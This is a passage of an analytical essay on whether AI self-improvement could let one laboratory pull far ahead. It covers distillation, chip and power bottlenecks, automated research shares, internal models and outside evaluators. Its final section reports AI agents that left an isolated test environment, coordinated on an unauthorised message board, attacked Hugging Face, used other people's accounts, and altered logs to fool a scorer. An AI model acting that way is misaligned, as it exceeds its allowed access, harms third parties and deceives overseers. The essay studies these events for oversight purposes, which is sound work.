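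The same dealings may stay hidden from everyone else. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model. Those customers would have overestimated Moonshot's model, whereas the usual fear about hidden growth is that outsiders will underestimate a system.

### How long leads last

If improvements spread quickly, no project should stay far ahead for long. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that models with published weights trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Ho and colleagues combined many tests into a common scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Four months of progress at that rate is about 0.18 units, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 55%.

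The lead also changes often. According to Epoch AI, the top model on its capabilities index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the typical leader stayed there for about seven weeks. Hanson would expect this if laboratories learn from one another. It could also happen if several well-funded laboratories made the same progress independently, each taking the lead when it released a new model.

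A list of leaders is not enough to distinguish these explanations. It does not show how far ahead each leader was, and it omits models that a laboratory has not released. Suppose one laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in July, while a rival finishes an equally good model in May and releases it in June. The list would show the rival taking the lead, although it was four months behind.

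The four-month lag has a similar weakness. It is measured on models the public can test, and a follower may look closer than it is if its training concentrates on the skills that tests measure. According to Anthropic, the campaigns it detected in February focused on a few valuable abilities, such as programming, reasoning and using software tools. A model trained on many of another model's outputs in these areas could match it there and remain much weaker elsewhere.

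Followers may also depend on the leader. If a laboratory keeps up mainly by distilling the leader's models, its progress will slow when the leader stops selling access to them. Anthropic says that the rapid advances of the Chinese laboratories depend "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. It uses this claim to argue for export controls, so it has an interest in making the dependence sound strong. If the claim is right, a small lag shows only that followers can keep up while the leader sells access to its best models.

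So far the leading AI companies have kept selling their models. Hanson predicted the same for ems (brain emulations), writing that the revenue would be irresistible even if sales led to more leaks. The temptation to sell is weaker for a company that has plenty of money or values a new model more for its own research than for what customers would pay.

The same lag would matter more if progress sped up. A project four months ahead is about 1.26 times as capable as its rivals if capability doubles once a year, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. A four-month lag is therefore reassuring only if progress continues at roughly the present pace.

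### Chips, power and the basement

In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that how far a leader can pull ahead also depends on whether one competitor's use of something stops others from using it. Any number of projects can use a good design at once, unless patents prevent it. But an AI that took over poorly defended computers could keep other AIs off them. Today model weights are like designs because copying them costs almost nothing, but two projects cannot both have all of the same chip's time. What a model has learned can therefore spread to other projects while the computing power needed to use it remains concentrated.

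Anthropic says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. It argues that restricting chip sales to China therefore limits the scale of this copying as well as the direct training of models.

The leading laboratories are not self-sufficient either. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use for training, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory used with those chips. The laboratories also need electricity, buildings and money. Tom's Hardware puts American investment in AI development and computing at hundreds of billions of dollars.

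Competitors even supply one another. In 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement to use computing capacity from SpaceX, whose AI business makes the competing Grok models. Hanson argued that a leader who depends on other firms makes them richer too, and here the gains go directly to a competitor. SpaceX also knows roughly how much capacity Anthropic is buying.

Byrnes uses the phrase "brain in a box in a basement" for a small team that builds an extremely capable AI with very little computing power. If a server with eight AI chips uses ten kilowatts, a household could not run many of them. By contrast, a cluster of 100,000 chips would use 125 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 100,000 American homes. A project of that size would need a power supplier, permits and probably lenders. Satellite images would show its buildings, electrical substations and cooling equipment, which analysts can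 use to estimate the site's power use.

None of these outsiders would learn much about the AI itself. An electricity company knows how much power a data centre uses, but that could be the same whether the chips were answering customers' questions, training a public model or running a secret one. A laboratory that discovered how to train twice as efficiently could double its progress without ordering another chip. Suppliers can reveal that a large project exists and roughly how much it could compute, and they would probably notice if it tried to become ten times larger, but they are much less likely to notice what it does with the capacity it already has.

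The evidence from suppliers would disappear if Byrnes is right that intelligence needs little computing power. Today's projects are visible because their methods are expensive, and projects using a much cheaper method would not be.

### What keeps improvements in

Leading companies publish less than they used to about how they build their systems, which favours the closed project that Yudkowsky expected. Every major laboratory could use the transformer because Google had published it. But Tom's Hardware describes the models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as proprietary and mostly opaque in their design and development.

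Distillation only partly makes up for this secrecy. A competitor can train its own model on millions of Claude's answers without learning how Anthropic chose its training text or organised its training. The answers may reveal nothing about a new method that makes training cheaper. The competitor gains some of the current model's abilities, but Anthropic keeps its advantage in making the next one.

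Companies also decide who may use their models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It says the distillation campaigns it detected targeted models that were already generally available. Outsiders cannot distil a model until they have access to it, so the time a laboratory keeps a model private adds to its lead. If a laboratory uses a model privately for three months and its rivals need two months after release to copy it, they will be at least five months behind.

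Better defences can have a similar effect. According to Infobae, Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, then turned to the older Opus 4.6 when Fable's defences proved too difficult. Zhipu could still learn from the older model, but the newest abilities stayed inside Anthropic for longer. Anthropic also shares signs of these campaigns with other laboratories and cloud companies, which helps the leaders protect their work from everyone else.

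Few projects are worth copying. According to MeriTalk, the American agencies listed variants of four model families as targets: Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The cost of chips helps explain the small number, since a company with an excellent idea may be unable to afford to try it at the largest scale. The four developers can watch and imitate one another, but a laboratory ahead of all the others has no better model to distil.

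How much of its progress a project makes in-house therefore probably depends on whether it is ahead or behind. A follower can get most of its progress from published weights and other companies' outputs, while the leader has to make more of its own, though it still learns from public research and buys its chips. Borrowing from other companies' models lets followers catch up without helping the leader advance, and the leader matters most for Yudkowsky's scenario.

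Applied to the present industry, Hanson's main factors point in both directions.

| Hanson's factor | Effect now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information leaks | Narrow gaps | Developers train on published weights and on competitors' outputs, and open models trail closed ones by about four months. |
| Shared standards | Narrow gaps | Models of different designs can learn from the same text, though hidden traits pass mainly between close relatives. |
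| Interdependence | Narrows gaps | Laboratories share chip suppliers, and Anthropic buys computing from a competitor. |
| Unequal resources | Widen gaps | Training at the frontier takes enormous amounts of money, chips and power. |
| Legal barriers | Widen gaps between countries | The United States restricts chip sales to China, and Anthropic does not sell Claude there. |
| Sharing deals | Both | Laboratories work together against distillation, which helps them but makes it harder for others to catch up. |
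| Lumpy design | Could widen gaps | The transformer brought a very large gain, but Google published it. A company that made a similar discovery today might keep it secret. |
| Cumulative advantage | Unclear | The public lead changed hands 17 times in just over two years, but the count leaves out unreleased models. |

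## How far AI systems now improve AI

A laboratory's lead could reinforce itself if its best model did much of the work on the next one. In the filing for its 2026 share sale, quoted by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic says that each version of Claude helps build the next, "further strengthening our leadership position". Anthropic has an obvious incentive to tell investors this, and its published figures support only part of the claim.

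A private loop needs a high in-house share of progress and a high automated share of research work. Laboratories publish figures only for the automated share, which is weak evidence of the in-house share. For example, a start-up that rented Claude to do nearly all its research would have an automated share close to 1, but it would lose Claude if Anthropic closed its account.

A rise in the share of AI research that is automated does not prove that recursive improvement is under way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive improvement as a process in which the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next, and points out that AI systems can do a growing share of research without this happening.

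In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues collect figures that suggest a rough ceiling on the in-house share. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. At 4.5-fold growth, computing accounts for 58% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, and algorithms for 42%. Most laboratories buy their chips, so their in-house share could hardly exceed 42% even if they had invented every algorithm themselves. A higher estimate, that algorithms improve tenfold a year, raises the ceiling to about 60%. Both ceilings are uncertain because since 2024 few companies have disclosed how much computing they use for training.

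### What the laboratories report

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. People wrote only part of the rest, which also includes code that other programs generated automatically. By September, according to Rai, Claude's share had passed 90%.

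The amount of code has grown even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The average for the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the filing. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, and the increase doesn't show that Anthropic's research became five times as productive over the summer. Favaro and Clark had already warned that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

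Anthropic also surveyed its staff in March 2026. The median answer among 130 employees on its research teams was that Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey, and had not made clear what the figure meant or how far the company believed it.

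Anthropic's tests suggest that Claude is much better at carrying out research than at choosing it. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

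In another experiment, Claude agents (copies of the model that carry out long tasks by themselves) studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

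Anthropic tested models' judgement by collecting 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a wrong choice and asking models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. A model with this record would be useful for advising researchers, but it would be a poor replacement for them.

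In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it does the whole task without a person. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

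According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including staff messages, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the level itself, if the same model rated both months.

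The 26% also differs from the automated share, because people still supervise the tasks Claude leads, and Claude does part of many others. If Claude did 90% of the work in tasks it leads, half in those where it collaborates, and none in the rest, the automated share would be about 55%. With an in-house share of 42%, Claude would then be responsible for less than a quarter of the progress that Anthropic uses.

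OpenAI published a similar account, *Research acceleration*, in September 2026. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

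People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded, so its success rates have the same weakness as Anthropic's index.

### Two outside checks

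In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do a whole research project. They gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' original authors graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The graders knew their own answers and may have favoured similar ones, and two projects are a very small sample. Even so, the result is consistent with the laboratories' finding that their models are weakest at deciding what to investigate.

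METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with access to internal information about training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR found that growth in computing did not explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research.

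About a month earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes its tests of the model, had reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The two findings are compatible. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, although the uncertainty in METR's estimate extends well above two.

METR's study is the best evidence so far on how much AI speeds up work at a leading laboratory, but outsiders cannot check much of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that the test index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Staff used Claude mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that Claude's autonomous contributions might soon matter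 more.

### Why the slow parts set the pace

Code per engineer had grown more than 45-fold, while progress had less than doubled. Such a gap is normal when only part of a job speeds up. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI speeds up 80% of the work. Even if that 80% becomes instantaneous, the rest still takes 20 days, so the project goes at most five times as fast. If AI makes the 80% only four times as fast, the project takes 40 days, which is 2.5 times as fast as before.

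Amdahl's law says that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the time taken by the other parts allows. The law also limits the speedup that Anthropic's index could imply. If the index measured time, cutting the time for all Claude-led work to zero would make research only 1.35 times as fast.

Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic has already reached one such limit, because Claude produces code faster than people can review it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes another Anthropic study, which found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. The share of sessions staff spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

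Faster or cheaper AI labour does little to ease such limits unless AI can also take over the tasks that people still do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents these two effects with separate parameters, η and μ. When technology improves by 1%, each unit of computing supplies η% more AI research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%.

In the 100-day project, the human-only share is 20%, which limits the gain to fivefold. If μ is 1, doubling the level of technology halves that share to 10% and raises the limit to tenfold. If μ is 0.5, the share falls only to about 14%, and the limit rises to about sevenfold. A laboratory could therefore have an enormous number of cheap AI researchers and still depend heavily on a few people.

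### Can more thinking replace more computing?

Even a fully automated laboratory would need chips for experiments, because researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other development work, and 10% to final training runs. If AI supplied far more researchers, they would have to share the same chips.

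How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. When σ is above 1, a large enough supply of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Economists often write research output as (½Lʳ + ½Eʳ)^(1/r), where L is labour, E is computing for experiments, and r = 1 − 1/σ. If both start at 1 and labour then grows a hundredfold while computing stays fixed, output varies greatly with σ.

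| σ | Research output after labour grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 30 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | Just under twice as much |
| 0 | No change |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for leading AI laboratories from changes in the relative prices of staff and computing. Their baseline model implied that labour and computing are strong substitutes, so self-improvement might accelerate without more chips. Their alternative model put σ at about 0, so extra labour would achieve little without extra computing.

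The alternative model accounts for the growing size of experiments. Suppose a laboratory has ten times as much research computing as two years ago, but its largest model also takes ten times as much computing to train. Its research computing has grown tenfold by the first measure, but not at all by the alternative model's measure, which is the number of full-sized experiments it can run. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on computing and wages, and proposed randomised trials to settle the question.

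The answer therefore depends on how many important discoveries need full-sized experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the value of some innovations appears only at large scale, which suggests that many discoveries do need them. But better researchers can learn more from the same chips by choosing experiments well and stopping bad ones early.

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought set out the condition for a software-only intelligence explosion. Once AI systems did all the research, software could improve at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of chips if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubled the software's efficiency. This would be much harder to achieve if σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, were low.

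Events at OpenAI in August 2026 suggest that chips are still scarce. On 7 August the company restricted work on Astra, its newest model, for security reasons. In the following week, the computing that researchers used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Work on other models expanded to use about 85% of the freed computing. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, though nobody has reported how much they learned from them.

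### The strength of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues model a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. They ask whether this loop would make progress speed up even if nobody added people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

Their test multiplies three elasticities, each of which measures the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The elasticities measure how algorithms respond to research effort, how research effort responds to AI capability, and how AI capability responds to better algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If it is below 1, algorithms keep improving, but at a falling percentage rate unless someone adds more people or chips.

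They set the first elasticity at 1 because algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year while staff and experimental computing also roughly tripled. For the third, they measured capability on Epoch AI's index, which rises by about 6.5 points when training computing grows 2.7-fold, and assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing.

With those values, the product reaches 1 if each additional point on the index raises research effort by about 15%. That extra effort makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more point to the index.

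To estimate how close laboratories were to self-sustaining progress, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. If Anthropic's staff were right about the fourfold gain in output, as the comparison assumes, output rose by about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). At that rate, each point leads to a little over half a point more, so a burst of progress would fade without help from outside the loop.

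They concluded that feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but that it appeared to be strengthening. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, which supports their conclusion that feedback was still too weak. However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the increase would have been 19% a point, well above the threshold. OpenAI's own use of AI was certainly growing quickly. The company reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

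Better data could change the answer in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for what laboratories spend running AI systems for research, and almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability. They also assume that algorithms and computing are interchangeable, which conflicts with evidence that algorithms help more at large scale.

The loop might also strengthen for only some kinds of work. AI systems could become extremely good at improving code, where a computer can check the result, without becoming better at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Progress would then speed up for a while and slow again. For example, if two parts of training each use half the computing and AI eliminates the computing needed for one, training becomes twice as efficient, but any further gains have to come from the other part.

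In another loop in the model, revenue from capable models pays for chips and data, which make the next models more capable. This loop is already powerful at Anthropic, where revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, according to Rai. But it depends on customers and chip makers. A laboratory that kept its best models to itself, as Hanson's imaginary UberTool kept its best tools, would lose much of the income that pays for its growth.

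### Weak loops before strong ones

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, because many people are trying and even a mediocre version is worth having. That version will speed up research a little, and later ones will speed it up more. Growth could still become extremely fast, but AI would not go from negligible to overwhelming power in a single step.

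Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, far above anything in the historical record, so people would live through enormous changes before the fastest growth began.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the leap in ability from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to develop technology, so an easy improvement could go unused for a long time. He argued that developers would find such improvements sooner because they look for useful abilities all the time.

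When the two discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky agreed that weaker systems would come before stronger ones, but he did not expect the weaker ones to transform the economy first. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep early AI out of much of the economy, and that progress could still speed up abruptly near the end.

The record so far supports Christiano on the order of events. AI systems now speed up research at a leading laboratory, by less than a factor of two on METR's estimate, but the feedback loop still appears too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. Christiano predicted this intermediate stage. It counts against any version of FOOM in which AI contributes almost nothing to its own development until it suddenly takes over.

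Yudkowsky has been closer to right about the economic effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Christiano's test is still unresolved, since world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. If research accelerates much further before the economy does, anyone watching for his four-year doubling would miss that acceleration.

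A weak loop is also little help in predicting when a strong one will follow. The share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months, so the intermediate stage could be short. It could also last many years if the remaining tasks are the hardest to automate. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Fermi's pile also went through a long stage with k below 1, but his team could measure k as they built it.

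At least two laboratories have reached the intermediate stage at about the same time, and both sell models that can do research. A competitor can rent much of the help that Anthropic gets from Claude, as Alibaba allegedly did when it used Claude to work on new model designs. The loop could put one laboratory far ahead only if it became self-sustaining there well before it did elsewhere, or if the laboratory stopped selling the models that drive it.

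## What outsiders and developers have been able to see

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. According to them, both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some people at the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of selling them, while others question whether the companies should train new ones at all.

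Under one proposal, companies would keep their most capable models internal, and outsiders would benefit from them only through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. A company that did this would closely resemble Hanson's imaginary UberTool.

Mills does not name her sources, and some have a reason to stress the danger because they fear that executives will put profit before safety. The companies have confirmed less. OpenAI told her its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company has announced a general halt, and that OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models on 17 November, a week before Mills's article appeared.

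### Models in private use

Outsiders can rarely tell when a laboratory began using a model, because the laboratory usually chooses when to mention it. Some of the best-dated cases come from mathematics, since anyone with the right training can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it.

OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems in February 2026, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). In May it published a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which it had found while evaluating an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then presented solutions to problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade, and credited them to an internal version of Astra. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, linked to the announcement on 1 August. Astra was released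 in early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

For about five weeks, outsiders knew of a model they could not use. OpenAI must have had it for longer, because its staff had to prepare the manuscripts and the model had to translate each argument into Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. The company did not say when that work began.

In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from another unreleased model. Seven weeks later, Mills still described that model as unreleased. She also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. According to Exame, the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library said they had formally verified the proof. Axios had mentioned an unreleased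 research model on 8 September. If it was the same one, Anthropic had been using it privately for at least eleven weeks by the time Mills wrote.

All these periods are minimums, and they leave out any model that a company never mentioned. The reported results also show the models at their best. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

The ten proofs were also cheap. OpenAI estimated that finding them cost roughly $2,000 at its prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Willison took this to be the cost per proof, which would make the total about $20,000. Either way, the work was too small for an electricity company or chip supplier to notice.

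The public learned of another internal model only because AI agents left their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. A week later it explained that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release and had since deactivated.

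*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, depicts much greater secrecy. The leading AI company uses its best models to speed up its own research, while the public has access only to weaker ones. The managers approve of this research, so it is hidden from the world but not from the developers. Later, the company's safety staff find signs that the newest model has been working against them, and someone leaks their memo to a newspaper.

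The leak is one of the more plausible parts of the scenario. More than two dozen people talked to Mills about models their companies had not released. They revealed that strong models existed and that colleagues were worried about them, but said little about what the models could do. A competitor or regulator would have learned that there was something to ask about, but Hanson's argument about leaks requires competitors to learn enough to copy.

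### What companies have to disclose

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the rules at the start of that year. Companies had to disclose very little about how they developed and used models internally, and most of their duties began only when they released a model to outsiders. Public release also brings scrutiny, because users run into problems, complain, and often get the company to respond. A model that only employees use doesn't get this scrutiny, although decisions about its use help determine what the company can release later.

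California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, is a partial exception. It requires the largest developers to send a state office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state could therefore know about a model that is still hidden from the public. The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models that a company places on the market, and its preamble excludes some purely internal uses.

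Officials may also struggle to get information when they ask for it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, and sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigators. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he alleges that the company sent little more than public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

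No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. But if Bonta is right, a state that can legally demand documents learned only slightly more than newspapers had reported.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the company also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

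The four assignments differ considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for two of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi compares all four with Altman's promise.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months, with access only to employees whom OpenAI has approved |
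| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and error | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks, with no right to publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

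Critics say that this falls well short of an employee's access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an evaluator might learn what staff were worried about. OpenAI answered that the industry had no standards for such assessments yet, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. It also said that evaluators could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list.

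The programme gives outsiders some protection against a company that wants to hide bad news. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information from its reports because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. The protection is weaker for what employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

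Under its terms with OpenAI, Transluce will examine at least one model that the company uses only internally. Its staff are not allowed to publish what they find about that model, but their full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the model turned out to be unexpectedly capable, the committee would learn of it without the public knowing.

These assessments had produced little by the end of 2026. Transluce planned to start its six-week assessment in early December, so it would run into January. Transluce hopes to do a longer one in early 2027. Apollo did not announce a starting date, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

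The assignments also focus on whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. METR's earlier study of Anthropic addressed self-improvement more directly because it measured the pace of progress. An evaluator looking for hidden growth would need both kinds of evidence, since a model could become more capable without breaking any rule its developers had written.

### The attack that Hugging Face noticed first

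The Hugging Face attack is a good test of how quickly developers notice unexpected behaviour, because both OpenAI and Hugging Face published dates. OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents' actions were unauthorised, but they were not self-improvement, because the agents were aiming for a better score on the test rather than trying to make themselves or later models more capable.

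Most of the following dates come from OpenAI's technical report, as cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | The activity leading up to the attack began. |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack began. |
| 11–13 July | The attack reached its height. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack. |
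| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. |

OpenAI therefore identified its agents nine days after the attack peaked, twelve days after its main part began, and at least seven weeks after the first activity that led to it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it made its announcement.

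OpenAI first said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. But California Attorney General Bonta writes in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims to have become aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's staff may well have traced the activity to their own agents without being told where to look, but the alert that OpenAI dates to 19 July came three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the attack.

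OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators roughly 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which they used to work out why agents had taken part. Some agents had altered records of their actions, mainly to fool the test's automatic scorer, but enough evidence remained for people to reconstruct what had happened.

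This differs from the problem Yudkowsky raised in 2008, of changes too numerous and complicated for anyone to follow. People could understand the agents' messages, but nobody read them in time. Volume was still a problem, since someone reading one message a minute for eight hours a day would need 146 days to read all 70,000. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

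Hugging Face stopped the attack with help from a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. This offers Hanson some support, because when improvements spread through an economy, the firms that one project's AI might harm also get better at noticing it.

OpenAI went back through its records and by 28 July had found a few more cases in which its models had used other people's accounts, some during unrelated tests. ITPro describes a wave of similar admissions after the attack, including one about an Australian government website. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how hard people have looked, and a year may have few reported incidents only because nobody checked.

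The faster a system improves itself, the more a delay in noticing matters. If developers took nine days to notice, a system whose capability doubled every year would gain less than 2% in that time, one that doubled every month would gain about 23%, and one that doubled every day would become 512 times as capable. OpenAI's response in July would have been quick enough for growth at anything like the present pace, but far too slow for a FOOM lasting days.

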